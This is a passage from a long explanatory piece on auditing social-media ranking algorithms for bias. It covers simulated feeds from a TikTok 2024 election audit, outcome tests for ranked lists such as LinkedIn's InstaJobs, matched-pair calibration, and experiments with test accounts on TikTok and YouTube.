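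| Weighted by | Simulated skew, no penalty for age |
|---|---|
| Plays | 0.036 |
| Shares | 0.029 |
| Likes | 0.027 |
| Comments | −0.009 |
| Likes per recommendation | −0.009 |
| Channel followers | −0.015 |
| All measures combined | −0.044 |
| Observed feed | 0.204 |

No version of the simulation came close to the observed skew of 0.204. The highest simulated skew was 0.036, and 46 of the 54 versions in the preprint's table leaned Democratic. The state figures given earlier imply an average observed skew of between 0.11 and 0.17, so the researchers must have calculated 0.204 in some other way. But even 0.11 is three times the highest simulated value.

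Almost all of the observed skew comes from attack videos, which account for 0.188, compared with about 0.016 for videos that support a party. For supportive videos, several models match the real feed, and some lean further Republican. Weighting by plays, for example, gives 0.102. So the evidence against an engagement-only explanation comes from attack videos. *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* reports that anti-Democratic videos made up 14.2% of what Democratic-trained accounts saw, while anti-Republican videos made up 5.8% of what Republican-trained accounts saw.

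### A pool that TikTok had already chosen

The researchers drew their simulated feeds from videos that TikTok had already served to their accounts. If TikTok had kept some Democratic videos out of feeds altogether, the simulation would be missing them too. As with the ratio test, the result could also mislead, because a draw weighted by likes would lean Democratic if Democratic videos had needed more likes to be served, but also if a few of them were very popular.

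In Dolan (2026), *TikTok disproportionately served anti-Democratic videos during the 2024 election, study finds*, co-author Talal Rahwan says that the gaps "survived 48 robustness checks". These are weaker evidence than 48 independent checks would be. They all use the same pool, so a fault in it would affect every check. Many of the measures also rise and fall together, since a video with many plays usually has many likes.

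The likes model's skew of 0.027 is puzzlingly low given the preprint's other figures. The preprint labels 2,535 different videos as Republican-aligned, 1,844 as Democratic-aligned and 3,389 as neutral, so a draw from these that ignored engagement would have a skew of about 0.09. The preprint also reports that Republican-aligned videos had slightly more likes on average, so weighting by likes should raise the skew, other things being equal.

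Neutral videos with huge numbers of likes may have taken up many of the draws, which would pull the skew towards zero without making the partisan videos any more balanced. Or the pool may have included the training videos, of which Democratic-trained accounts watched more. Either way, the simulation's design would explain part of the gap between the simulated and observed skews. An unweighted draw would help settle this, but the preprint's table of models doesn't include one. The team has published its data and code, so anyone could run it.

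A separate collection of videos partially supports the audit's claim that Republican videos were not much more engaging. *Toxic politics and TikTok engagement in the 2024 U.S. election* (Biswas, Javadian Sabet and Lin, 2025) analysed 51,680 political videos from the same campaign. Republican-leaning videos had a median of 4,428 views and 664 interactions, compared with 4,359 views and 739 interactions for Democratic-leaning videos. These medians don't show how the most popular videos compared. *Exposure to news and political content on TikTok* (Ge, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) recorded another 217,064 distinct videos using about 200 test accounts. Those could serve as a second pool, but TikTok's ranking selected them too.

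### Equal treatment of an unequal supply

The simulation draws videos at random, weighted by their public engagement counts, so every account gets the same expected mix. It therefore leaves out predictions of what each user will engage with, although whether an account had watched Democratic or Republican videos made the biggest difference in the audit.

Once a feed adds personal prediction, an even-handed ranking rule can still show Republican and Democratic accounts different shares of videos from their own side. Suppose 60% of the available partisan videos are Republican-aligned and 40% are Democratic-aligned, and the ranking makes a video four times as likely to appear if it comes from the account's own side. Out of every 100 available videos, a Republican account has 60 on its side, which count as 240 against 40, so 86% of the partisan videos it sees come from its own side. A Democratic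 account has 40, which count as 160 against 60, so its share is 73%, or 13 points lower.

The audit found this pattern. The simple model reproduces the partisan mix in all three states if Republican-aligned videos made up between 61% and 67% of the supply. The pattern could therefore arise without any rule that treats the parties differently. However, the fit isn't evidence that supply was the cause, because a model with two adjustable numbers can always fit two results.

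Nobody knows what the real supply of videos was. The 50 largest Democratic channels had published 83,703 videos and their Republican counterparts 48,642, which is evidence against this explanation, but smaller creators may have published more Republican videos. There may also have been more attacks on Democrats than on Republicans, because Democrats held the presidency and a sitting government is an obvious target. Among the labelled videos, 1,949 attacked Democrats and 1,177 attacked Republicans, but TikTok had selected all of them. Counting attack videos in a sample collected without the feed would test supply better than trying another set of engagement weights.

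### Cross-party comments and hidden measures

The study did test one form of personal prediction. If Democrats engage with Republican videos more than Republicans engage with Democratic ones, TikTok has a reason to show Democrats more from the other side. To test this, the study used a language model to label each sampled comment by party. Republican-aligned comments made up 13.4% of those on Democratic-aligned videos, while Democratic-aligned comments made up 10.3% of those on Republican-aligned videos. This difference is in the opposite direction from what the explanation requires, but it was too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.59).

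Comments are also a poor measure of interest. A Democrat who angrily watches a video attacking Harris to the end gives TikTok a strong signal of interest without leaving a comment.

In a regression that controlled for the state, the week, several engagement measures and the share of opposing comments, the odds that a recommended video came from the other side were 2.8 times as high for Democratic-trained accounts as for Republican-trained ones. Videos with more opposing comments were recommended across party lines more often, so cross-party interest seems to be related to who sees a video. But cross-party interest, as measured by comments, doesn't explain the gap between the two groups of accounts.

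The last check deals with signals that only TikTok can see, such as skips and viewing time. The researchers imagined a hidden measure and gave each video a random score on it, using the same type of distribution for both parties but a higher average for Republican videos. For a draw weighted by these scores to produce the observed skew, the gap between the averages had to be 98 times the partisan gap in likes. The researchers argued that such a measure is unlikely to exist.

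The figure is so large mainly because the gap in likes was so small. On a scale from 0 to 1, Republican videos led by 0.0009, and 98 times that is about 0.09. Other comparisons give much lower multiples:

| Measure | Partisan gap (0–1 scale) | Size of hidden gap needed, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 0.0009, Republican lead | 98 |
| Comments, likes, shares and plays combined | 0.021, Republican lead | 9.4 |
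| Verified channel | 0.156, Democratic lead | 1.1, in the Republican direction |

Verification, TikTok's badge for confirmed accounts, was much more common among Democratic videos. A hidden measure could produce the observed skew if it favoured Republican videos about as strongly as verification favoured Democratic ones. A gap that large is plausible, because the study found one nearly as large in verification.

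The multiples also depend on the assumed distribution. Those in the table are based on a lognormal distribution, in which most videos score low and a few score very high. With a normal distribution, the multiple for likes rises to 355 and the one for verification to 3.9. Outsiders don't know how skips or viewing time are distributed on TikTok, so they can't tell which figures are more realistic. The hidden measure also gives each video the same score for all viewers, so the check can't cover a signal that depends on who is watching. The check makes a hidden signal that closely resembles likes an unlikely explanation, but it provides much less evidence about skips.

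### Training, watching and transcripts

The larger share of politicians among the Democratic training channels could also have affected the results. TikTok's algorithm could have treated watching Senator Bernie Sanders as a sign of interest in Congress, and shown the account politics from both sides.

The choice of training channels can't have affected the accounts with no political training. Of the political videos these accounts received, 24% were Republican-aligned and 7% Democratic-aligned, which suggests that training was not the whole cause of the imbalance. But only 3.8% of their transcribed videos were political, all of these accounts were in Georgia, and an uneven supply of partisan videos could explain their feeds too.

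All the accounts watched passively, so a Democratic-trained account watched a video attacking Democrats for ten seconds, as it did any other video. A real Democrat might skip such videos and soon see fewer, or watch them angrily and see more. TikTok's objection to the fake accounts in the search study also applies here. But both groups of accounts behaved the same way after training, so their artificial behaviour alone doesn't explain why one group received more attacks on its own side.

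The team could label only the 26% of recommendations that came with an English transcript, but the missing transcripts are a smaller problem than they first appear. As a check, three political science students watched random samples of 2,000 videos without transcripts for each party's accounts. Fewer of these videos were political, but the partisan mix of those that were did not differ significantly from that of the transcribed videos. The students also labelled 500 transcripts, and the language models' majority label for partisan stance matched theirs 96% of the time.

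The researchers don't claim to know why the feed was skewed. Co-author Yasir Zaki told Dolan that the team is not saying TikTok deliberately chose to favour Republicans. TikTok could investigate the cause far more directly than outsiders can. If it kept the candidate videos and predictions for these accounts, it could rank the same videos again without demotions or manual boosts and see how much of the skew remained.

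## Testing the order of results against engagement

The ratio test and the simulated feeds both depend on what each side has uploaded as well as on how the platform treats it. The order of search results allows a more direct comparison. If a platform sorts results only by expected engagement, a video in third place should on average earn at least as much engagement as the video in fourth, whichever side each is on. If critical videos regularly earn more engagement than the favourable videos just above them, the platform is ranking the critical videos lower than their engagement warrants.

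*An Outcome Test of Discrimination for Ranked Lists* (Roth, Saint-Jacques and Yu, 2021) developed this idea into a statistical test. It extended a test for discrimination that the economist Gary Becker proposed in 1957. Becker reasoned that an employer prejudiced against women will turn away women who are as good as the weakest men he hires, so the weakest women he hires will do better at the job than the weakest men.

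Yu and Saint-Jacques (2022), in *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace*, give an example with two groups of job candidates. When the employer hires anyone with at least a 60% chance of succeeding, the weakest hires in both groups succeed 60% of the time, even though the averages for all hires are 75% and 78%. When the employer requires at least a 40% chance from one group and 80% from the other, the weakest hires succeed 40% and 80% of the time, and this gap shows the double standard.

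A ranked list has no single bar that every item must clear, so Roth and colleagues compare neighbours in the list instead.

### The inequality and its proof

The auditor in their model can see the order of each list, the group each item belongs to, and each item's outcome, but not the information behind the ranking. The outcome, Y, could be 1 if the person liked the video and 0 if not. Assume for now that an item's place doesn't affect its outcome. Roth and colleagues call a system unbiased if it chooses the order that makes this sum as large as possible on average:

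w₁Y₁ + w₂Y₂ + w₃Y₃ + …

Y₁ is the outcome of the item ranked first, Y₂ of the item ranked second, and so on. The weights are positive and get smaller down the list, so a good outcome counts for more near the top. The best order therefore ranks items from the highest expected outcome to the lowest. An item's group matters only if it helps predict the outcome.

For any place a above a place b, an unbiased system must satisfy

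E[Y_a − Y_b | G = g] ≥ 0

where E means the average and g is a particular arrangement of groups in the list, such as a favourable video first and a critical one second. In words, among all lists with the same arrangement, the higher item must do at least as well on average as the lower one.

Suppose this is false, so that in lists with a favourable video in place a and a critical one in place b, the critical video does better by an average of d. Swapping the two videos in these lists, and leaving all other lists alone, gives the critical video's outcome the larger weight and the favourable one's the smaller. The sum for these lists then rises by an average of (w_a − w_b) × d. Both factors are positive, so the swap improves the result. This is a contradiction, because an unbiased system had already chosen the best possible order.

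The test only needs to compare adjacent places, because if third place does at least as well as fourth, and fourth at least as well as fifth, then third does at least as well as fifth. Even so, the groups in a list of 30 items from two groups can be arranged in more than a billion ways, so in practice Roth and colleagues look only at the groups of the two neighbours and ignore the rest of the list. This may make the test slightly less sensitive.

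They also prove that if every inequality holds, an unbiased system with some set of hidden information could have produced the same data. An auditor who sees only ranks, groups and outcomes can therefore catch some biased systems but can never prove that a system is unbiased.

### Correcting for position

People click more on whatever is near the top, so a higher item can do better only because of its place. If the same item would get (1 + γ) times as much engagement in place a as in place b, the auditor multiplies the lower item's engagement by that factor:

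E[Y_a − (1 + γ)Y_b | G = g] ≥ 0

This compares how much engagement the two items would get in the same position. A platform can estimate the position factor by swapping results at random, as *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) proposes. The effect of position may vary with context, so one average factor for a whole platform could be wrong for political searches.

In an invented example, a video gets twice as many likes in the higher of two positions as in the lower one. An auditor has records of 1,000 searches with each order of the two results.

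| | Favourable above critical | Critical above favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Upper video's like rate | 3% | 6% |
| Lower video's like rate, as observed | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| Lower video's like rate, corrected | 5% | 3% |
| Total likes in this order | 55 | 75 |
| Total likes if swapped | 65 | 60 |

When the favourable video is on top, its like rate is 3%, while the critical video below it would get 5% in the same position. This order breaks the rule, and swapping the two would bring ten more likes. When the critical video is on top, its like rate is 6%, compared with 3% for the favourable one, so that order is right. The system is ranking critical videos lower than their engagement justifies.

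Without the correction, the system would have passed, because 3% is more than 2.5%. As long as higher places attract more engagement, leaving out the correction can hide a bias but not create one, so an auditor who doesn't know the factor can still rely on a violation that appears in the raw rates. Overestimating the factor is more dangerous because it can make a fair ranking fail.

### The test at LinkedIn

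Roth and colleagues tried the test on InstaJobs, a LinkedIn system that notified members about new job postings. The system scored each member on the chance that they would apply and that their application would then get a recruiter's attention, and it notified everyone above a certain score. For each of about 193,000 jobs, the researchers ranked the 11 notified members with the highest scores, which gave ten pairs of neighbours. Because InstaJobs sent separate notifications and didn't show anyone a ranked list, there was no position effect to correct.

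When a woman ranked just above a man, the man had the better average outcome at all ten ranks, and the difference was statistically significant at eight. A joint result this strong would have been very unlikely if the system were unbiased (p = 0.0004). When a man ranked just above a woman, the man also did better, as the rule requires. The system was therefore ranking men too low for the outcome it was designed to predict.

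The researchers then looked at the scores directly and found that men had better outcomes than women with the same score. The system had therefore underestimated men, as the test on ranks had indicated. This check supports the method of inferring a bias in scores from ranks alone. Because it used the same outcomes as the test, it doesn't show that the outcome was a fair measure of merit.

Yu and Saint-Jacques estimated that if LinkedIn corrected the scores and sent the same number of notifications, more would go to men and fewer to women, and the total outcome would rise by almost 1%. The gain is small because the correction changes only who gets the last few notifications for each job, and those recipients are the least likely to apply or to interest a recruiter. LinkedIn has since retired this version of InstaJobs.

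The outcome included recruiters' reactions, and recruiters may have preferred men. Yu and Saint-Jacques set that possible bias aside because they wanted to measure only the bias the algorithm adds. Political engagement raises the same problem. If an organised campaign floods critical videos with likes and the platform ignores those likes, the test will show that the platform is suppressing them.

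### Small biases and matched pairs

The test can miss a bias because it averages close decisions with easy ones. Suppose a platform secretly subtracts 1.5 percentage points from the predicted like rate of every critical video. In 100 lists, a favourable video sits just above a critical one. In 80 of them, the favourable video's true like rate is one point higher, so the order is correct. In the other 20, the critical video's true rate is one point higher, and only the penalty keeps it below. On average, the upper video's true rate is 0.6 points higher, so the system passes the test even though a fifth of the lists are in the wrong order. The problem shrinks in lists with many similar items, because neighbours are closer in quality.

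*Matched Pair Calibration for Ranking Fairness* (Korevaar, McConnell and colleagues, 2023), by a team mostly from Meta, offers a more sensitive test for auditors who have the ranking scores. The test uses pairs of items in the same list that have nearly equal scores but belong to different groups, with the item from the group of interest scoring slightly lower. It averages the difference in outcomes over all such pairs. Because the scores are nearly equal, the average should be close to zero. If the group's items do clearly better on average, the system undervalues the group.

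In the example of the 100 lists, the critical video scores 2.5 points lower in the 80 easy cases and half a point lower in the other 20. An auditor who keeps only pairs whose scores are within one point of each other is left with those 20, where the penalty is obvious because the critical video always has the higher true rate.

Comparing items within the same list also matters. Scores can look accurate for both groups overall while undervaluing one of them for every viewer. In a simulation by Korevaar and colleagues, there are two types of viewer. The parameters imply the following for items with a score of 0.4:

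| | Group 1 items that are relevant | Group 2 items that are relevant |
|---|---|---|
| First type of viewer | 60% | 44% |
| Second type of viewer | 36% | 28% |

Group 1 should rank higher for both types of viewer. But if five sixths of group 1's items go to the second type and three quarters of group 2's go to the first, average engagement is exactly 40% for both groups, and an auditor who pooled all viewers would find nothing wrong.

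The researchers also tested the method on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings on a five-star scale. They trained a simple recommender on the earliest 80% of ratings and used the rest to check it. Viewers rated documentaries 0.28 stars higher than films from other genres to which the recommender had given slightly higher scores, so it was scoring documentaries too low. Lowering all documentaries' scores widened the gap to 0.51 stars, and raising them by the same amount almost eliminated it.

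Korevaar and colleagues describe access to scores as a fairly modest requirement. It is for a platform's own staff, but outsiders rarely have that access. The auditor also has to decide how close two scores must be for a pair to count. A wide limit brings back the easy cases, while a narrow one may leave too few pairs for a reliable average.

### Uses since 2025

According to *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026), LinkedIn now runs the adjacent-rank test on live systems as the Listwise Outcome Test. LinkedIn knows the race or ethnicity of only about 6% of its US members, so it estimates the probability that a member belongs to each group from their surname and location. Each pair of people ranked next to each other then counts towards every combination of groups in proportion to those probabilities. For example, if the upper person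 has a 70% chance of belonging to group A and the lower one a 40% chance of belonging to group B, the pair counts as 0.28 of an A-above-B pair.

LinkedIn found no significant violation in the top six places of a system that ranks members. It compared only two broad groups, because finer categories would have left too few pairs of each kind. Small biases can pass the test, so passing doesn't establish that the ranking is fair, although Osoba and colleagues write that it does.

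The same weighting could help with political videos when coders or language models are unsure which side a video favours. But uncertain labels bring the two groups' averages closer together, so a real difference looks smaller. The calculation also assumes that the labels of neighbouring items are independent, which may be wrong if a search engine places similar videos together.

Outside researchers have had less success getting engagement data. *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (Behzad, Devic and colleagues, 2025) audited the tool that recruiters use to find candidates. The researchers recorded the order of results, inferred each candidate's gender, and found that in nearly every search, women made up a smaller share of the first 25 results than of all the candidates returned. But they had no record of which candidates recruiters contacted or who replied, so they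 could measure exposure but not whether the men at the top were more likely to get a response than the women below them.

### What else can cause a violation

The proof assumes that the system can tell the groups apart. A platform with no political labels may still underestimate engagement with critical videos, perhaps because it has little data on the people who like them. It would then break the rule even though no one chose to penalise criticism. At LinkedIn, too, the test found a prediction error but gave no evidence of intent.

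The auditor also has to measure the outcome the system is designed to maximise. If the formula penalises hides, a critical video can get more likes than a favourable one and still score lower, so a test that used only likes would find a bias against the critical video even if the system had followed its formula. Using the full formula solves this problem but assumes the weights are unbiased. The ranking would pass the test even if someone at the company had set the penalty for hides in order to suppress criticism.

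Rules that apply to everyone can also cause violations. X lowers the score of an author's second and third posts in a feed. If a few prolific accounts produce most of one side's posts, many of those posts will sit below less engaging posts from the other side. To account for features the auditor can observe, Roth and colleagues compare items only with others that share those features. On X, an auditor could compare only each author's first post in the feed.

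A chronological feed would fail this test whenever one side's posts are more engaging, because it doesn't sort by engagement. Pairs from the same side help to identify this case. If the higher-ranked of two critical videos does no better than the lower one on the outcome the auditor measured, and the same is true of favourable videos, the system probably isn't ranking by that outcome.

### Data that could settle a dispute over search results

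The test requires data on the engagement each video received at a particular rank after a particular query. Public like counts are unsuitable because they combine likes from every place and search in which a video appeared. Among the outside studies, the one by Robertson and colleagues comes closest, since its browser extension recorded both the Google results people saw and the ones they clicked. The extension collected 226,035 search results from 418 people in 2020, according to Northeastern University, but only some of those results would form neighbouring pairs from opposite political sides.

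A smaller bias takes more pairs to detect. With the like rates in the invented example, an auditor would need about 2,000 searches with the favourable video on top to have an 80% chance of detecting the two-point gap. A half-point gap would take about 31,000. These figures assume that every search is independent, so an auditor who keeps seeing the same few videos would need more searches.

To settle a dispute over, say, TikTok's results for "Xinjiang", researchers would need the following from the platform:

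- The full order of results for each search, with the ranking scores and the formula in use that day.
- Every action in that formula, including skips and hides, for each item that appeared on the person's screen.
- Results from random swaps on similar searches, to correct for position.
- A record of any demotion, boost or author discount that changed an item's score.
- The candidate pool before filtering, with the reason for each removal.

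The EU's rules for vetted researchers could cover much of this data, including people's engagement history, according to Van Bael & Bellis' *Delegated Act on Data Access under the DSA* (2025). Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access* points out that applicants have to specify the data they want, which is difficult when they can't see what the platform stores.

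The candidate pool matters because the order of results doesn't show which videos were left out. A platform could delete nine out of ten critical videos, rank the rest fairly and pass both tests. *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2025) addresses yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a video appears in the results at all. One common test compares how often each group is accepted, and another compares how well the accepted members do. Either can wrongly suggest discrimination, but Gaebler and Goel prove that, under a common statistical assumption, at least one of them must be right. Agreement between the tests that there is bias against the same group is therefore much stronger evidence than either result alone.

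Comparing the shares of critical and favourable videos that appeared could separate the two invented platforms that had identical ratios in the earlier comparison of content with likes. On both platforms, the critical videos that appeared had more likes on average, which suggests bias against them. But on the platform with the same bar for all videos, critical videos were more likely to appear than favourable ones, so the two tests give conflicting results. On the platform with a higher bar for criticism, critical videos were less likely to appear (18.75% against 22.5%), so both tests suggest bias against them. An outsider could run this version of the test without data on engagement at each rank, but would need a reliable count of the videos that the search could have returned.

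## Changing the signals to see whether the feed follows

Only the platform has the data needed to test ranking order. But outsiders control the signals their own test accounts send, so they can check whether a ranking follows its users' behaviour. If it does, accounts that behave differently should soon receive different feeds.

### How a paired experiment works

The researcher sets up two accounts with the same age, location, device and viewing history. For the next 200 videos, one account likes every football video, while the other watches football videos for just as long without liking them. Both accounts then behave identically while the researcher records their feeds. The difference between the two feeds in the share of football videos is the estimated effect of liking.

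One pair of accounts isn't enough, because recommender systems include some randomness. Suppose the account that liked football gets 14 football videos in its next 100 and the other gets 9. The likes may have caused the difference, or the feeds may have differed that much without them. To check, the researcher also runs pairs of accounts that send the same signals. If those pairs often differ by five or more football videos, the original result is weak evidence that the likes changed the feed.

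Identical pairs also show how large the experiment has to be. The number of pairs needed is roughly

n = 8 × (s / d)² + 2

where d is the smallest effect worth detecting and s is the standard deviation of the differences within pairs, a measure of how much they vary. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% risk of a false alarm. If s is 10 percentage points, an effect of 10 points takes 10 pairs, an effect of 5 points takes 34, and an effect of 2 points takes about 200.

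*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the feeds of identical accounts differ. It compared videos from two feeds by the share of hashtags they had in common. For two accounts that behaved the same way, the average similarity was only 10%. Across all the control accounts with the same settings, it ranged from 2% to 28%. A score of 5% for two accounts that differed in one signal would therefore be weak evidence that the signal changed the feed, and the team tested most signals with only one or two pairs of accounts.

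Identical pairs can also reveal differences that the researcher didn't create. A faulty internet connection can cause these, as can a platform's own experiments, such as the safety change that TikTok withheld from some users.

### Watching, skipping and "Not Interested" on TikTok

In the most carefully matched experiment on TikTok, *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) copied accounts instead of training each one separately. They recorded what the phone app sent to TikTok's servers while an account watched videos. They then sent the same data from new accounts, so that TikTok treated these clones as if they had watched the videos too. To check the method, they made four clones of an account that had watched cooking videos and fetched the next 200 videos for each without sending any new signals. The clones got about as many cooking videos as the original, and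 far more than three accounts with no history.

In the main experiment, an account searched for cooking, fitness or sports betting and watched 25 of the results. It then went through 200 videos in its feed, watching those on its topic and skipping the rest. Cooking and sports betting each reached 44.5% of the feed, and fitness reached 38%. In the feed of an account that skipped everything, cooking made up 8.5% and the other topics 1.5% each.

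The researchers then gave clones of a cooking account different instructions. Each figure below combines two accounts and 400 videos.

| What the account did with cooking videos | Cooking videos in its feed |
|---|---|
| Watched them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them within two seconds | 16% |
| Watched them, then pressed "Not Interested" | 4.75% |

Skipping cut the share of cooking videos roughly in half. Pressing "Not Interested" lowered it to about the level of an account with no cooking history, even though the account had watched each video first. TikTok puts this button in the "Share" menu or behind a long press, so many people may never find it.

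Kaplan and colleagues repeated the comparison 15 times, five times for each topic. "Not Interested" worked significantly better than skipping in ten runs, and the two worked about equally well in the other five. But the effects often faded when accounts started watching the topic again. Of the 15 accounts that had been skipping it, 11 then received significantly more of it than accounts that kept skipping, as did 5 of the 15 that had used "Not Interested".

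The significance tests treat every video as an independent observation. Videos in one feed aren't independent, because watching one cooking video can lead to several more, so the real uncertainty is larger. The wide gaps in the table would probably remain significant under a test that accounted for this, but some of the closer results among the 15 runs might not.

*Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) used 22 test accounts on videos about the 2024 US election and found that TikTok also personalises the order of comments, mainly near the top. A researcher who saves a few comments to judge whether viewers approve of a video should therefore save them from more than one account.

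### How fast one interest fills a feed

*Dynamics of algorithmic content amplification on TikTok* (*EPJ Data Science*, 2026) measured how quickly TikTok responds to a new account's interests. The figures come from the 2025 preprint of the same title by Baumann, Arora and colleagues. The study used 42 test accounts between June and August 2024, each set up with an interest in gaming, food or both. A language model checked each video's description and hashtags for a match with the account's interest. If the video matched, the account liked it, replayed it up to three times and followed its creator. The account watched only 5–10% of any other video.

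| Interest | Average number of videos before the sharp rise | Matching videos over the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming | 66 | 67% |
| Food | 140 | 52% |
| Both | 93 | 67% |

For most accounts, the rise came within the first 200 videos, or about an hour and a half of viewing. TikTok removed the accounts that had no set interest, so the researchers had no neutral feeds for comparison. But the gaming accounts show how much food content TikTok served when an account hadn't signaled an interest in food. In the first five gaming runs, food made up 2.3% to 3.6% of videos, compared with an average of 52% for the food accounts.

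Baumann and colleagues also found that as feeds filled with matching videos, the average number of likes per video fell. This supports the explanation that feeds don't always show the videos with the most public likes because the system makes predictions for each user.

Hashtag variety also fell. The researchers measured it by dividing the number of different hashtags an account had seen by the total number it had seen. Accounts with more matching videos had lower scores, with correlations of −0.92 for gaming, −0.80 for food and −0.71 for both. This is partly automatic, because a feed full of gaming videos will repeat gaming hashtags. The measure also falls as an account watches more videos, and some accounts watched nearly twice as many as others. Even in the gaming feeds, about a third of the videos didn't match the account's interest.

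The European Commission has since made a similar point about TikTok, stating that the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more the feed recommends similar content (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds*, 2026). In November 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed or reduced the resulting "rabbit hole effect". TikTok disputes the findings.

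### Why accounts interested in news got so little of it

Ge and colleagues got very different results with about 200 test accounts during the 2024 US election. Even accounts that engaged only with news and politics averaged 1.60 political videos and fewer than 0.30 news videos per session. Tomkins, Ge and Rothschild (2025), in *How candidates evoke identity and issues on TikTok*, describe what appear to be the same accounts, which used TikTok in a browser for 30 minutes twice a day. If these accounts went through videos at the same pace as Baumann and colleagues' accounts, a session would contain about 67 videos, of which about 2.4% would be political and less than 0.5% news.

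Both results can be true, because news can increase many times over and still be a small share of a feed. If accounts with no interest in news received 0.03 news videos per session, an account that signaled interest and received 0.30 would get ten times as many. TikTok would be responding to the signal, but the user would hardly notice.

The supply of videos on a topic may also matter. Baumann and colleagues chose gaming and food because both are common on TikTok, and an account can't react to news videos that it never sees. But scarcity in ordinary feeds isn't a full explanation. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, sports betting rose from only 1.5% of the feed without signals to 44.5%. However, the betting account had first signalled its interest by searching for betting videos and watching 25 of them.

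Some of the news accounts' signals may never have reached the recommender. Tomkins and colleagues signalled the accounts' interests partly by having them follow lifestyle and news channels. When Mosnar and colleagues later requested their own accounts' records from TikTok, the viewing histories were almost complete, but most of the likes and follows were missing. Likes and follows were also missing for ordinary accounts that used only the website, while those made in the phone app appeared as expected. Mosnar and colleagues ran their accounts in early 2025, so the website may have worked differently during the election. Baumann and colleagues also used a browser, so replaying videos may have had most of the effect in their experiment.

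How much political content a study finds also depends heavily on its definitions. Ge and colleagues counted videos from news organisations separately and found that far more election videos came from everyday users. Greenfield, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What's Political on TikTok?*, asked real users to judge their own feeds, and these users considered 16.85% of the videos political. Their idea of politics covered 32 topics, making it much broader than election news. People with more interest in politics also saw more political videos.

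When a user shows interest in news, TikTok may serve political commentary instead. In a small study of the 2026 Scottish election, Election Analysis' *TikTok's For You Page recommendations during the Scottish Parliament election* found that a news-seeking account's feed shifted from institutional sources towards independent ones. A deliberate limit on news or politics could also explain Ge and colleagues' result, and their figures can't rule it out.

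Other accounts did get more political content. In the TikTok election audit, the share of political videos was several times larger for accounts trained on partisan videos than for accounts with no political training. Bekavac and Mayer ran a TikTok account that followed German political accounts and liked political posts, and about 9.7% of the content it received was political. Their Instagram account did the same with US politics, and the share in its Explore feed was about 41%. The difference is weak evidence about which platform responds more strongly, because they used only one account on each and the countries and elections differed.

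The best way to settle the question would be to train accounts on news, food and sports betting in the same way, in the phone app, and compare each group's feeds with those of accounts not trained on that subject. If the news accounts' feeds changed much less, the researcher could check whether TikTok had enough recent news videos to show them.

### How much of a feed past actions explain

Test accounts have short and artificial histories. For *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024), Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues instead used records donated by 347 TikTok users, and analysed the first 1,000 videos for 220 of them. They counted a video as personalised if it met any of seven conditions. One condition was that it shared a hashtag with a video the person had liked or watched to the end among the previous 50. A little over half of the videos met at least one condition.

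Many of these matches are coincidences, because unrelated videos often share a hashtag. When the researchers shuffled videos between users, 20% of the videos still met a condition. They concluded that TikTok drew on users' interests for 30% to 50% of recommendations.

The estimate depends on how many matches would occur by chance. If a share x of videos is personalised and 20% of the rest match by chance, then x + 0.2 × (1 − x) = 0.5, which makes x about 38%. The researchers also ran five test accounts that followed fixed or random rules, and 31% of those accounts' videos met a condition. Using 31% instead of 20% lowers x to about 28%. That may be too low, because TikTok could have been personalising the test accounts' feeds too.

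Even a real match doesn't show that the person's action caused the recommendation. Someone who likes football videos may live in a city where TikTok shows football to almost everyone. One of the seven conditions requires only that the same creator appeared among the previous 50 videos, so it doesn't involve any action by the person.

Vombatkere and colleagues also compared the quarter of users with the most personalised feeds with the quarter with the least. The most personalised group had liked 14% of their videos, compared with 3% in the least personalised group, and 30% of their videos came from creators they followed, compared with 2%. The researchers concluded that liking and following were the main causes of personalisation. But part of this result comes from how they measured personalisation. A person who likes more videos creates more chances for a later video to match a liked one,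 even if TikTok ignores likes.

Experiments on TikTok's website have produced different results about which signals matter most. *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok* (Boeker and Urman, 2022) found that following had the strongest effect, then liking, then watching a larger part of a video. When Mosnar and colleagues repeated parts of this work in early 2025, watching had the strongest effect, particularly when videos were replayed until the viewing time reached four times their length. TikTok may have changed its system in between, but the missing likes and follows could also explain the difference. Requesting the accounts' records is a useful check before concluding that a signal has no effect.

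### Choices and recommendations on YouTube

Someone's viewing history may be full of partisan videos because of their own choices, the recommender or both. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, separated these causes by giving four test accounts the same real viewing history. They did this for 125 histories from a panel of US desktop users and repeated most of the runs to allow for randomness.

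All four accounts watched the first 60 videos in a real person's watch history. One account then watched the next 60 videos in that history. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations. One always played the top video in the sidebar, another picked at random from the top 30 in the sidebar, and the last picked at random from the top 15 on the home page.

On average, the accounts that let YouTube choose watched less partisan videos than the account that copied the person. The gap was small for people who watched mostly centrist news and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. The researchers also measured videos' popularity by their views, likes and comments, and found that following the recommendations didn't consistently lead to more popular or less popular videos.

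However, YouTube had already influenced the real histories by recommending some of the videos in them. The experiment estimates what would happen if someone with a certain history stopped choosing videos, but it can't show how they came to have that history. People also don't pick recommendations at random, so a partisan viewer might choose the few partisan videos on a mostly moderate page.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues also tested how quickly YouTube responds when viewing habits change. After playing 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history on each account, they switched to a centrist viewer's history. Far-right videos almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos of the switch, but a few remained on the home page after 90. When they played 120 far-right videos before switching, the home page changed more slowly, while the sidebar changed at the same rate. An auditor who records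 only the sidebar or only the home page could therefore misjudge how long YouTube keeps using old signals.

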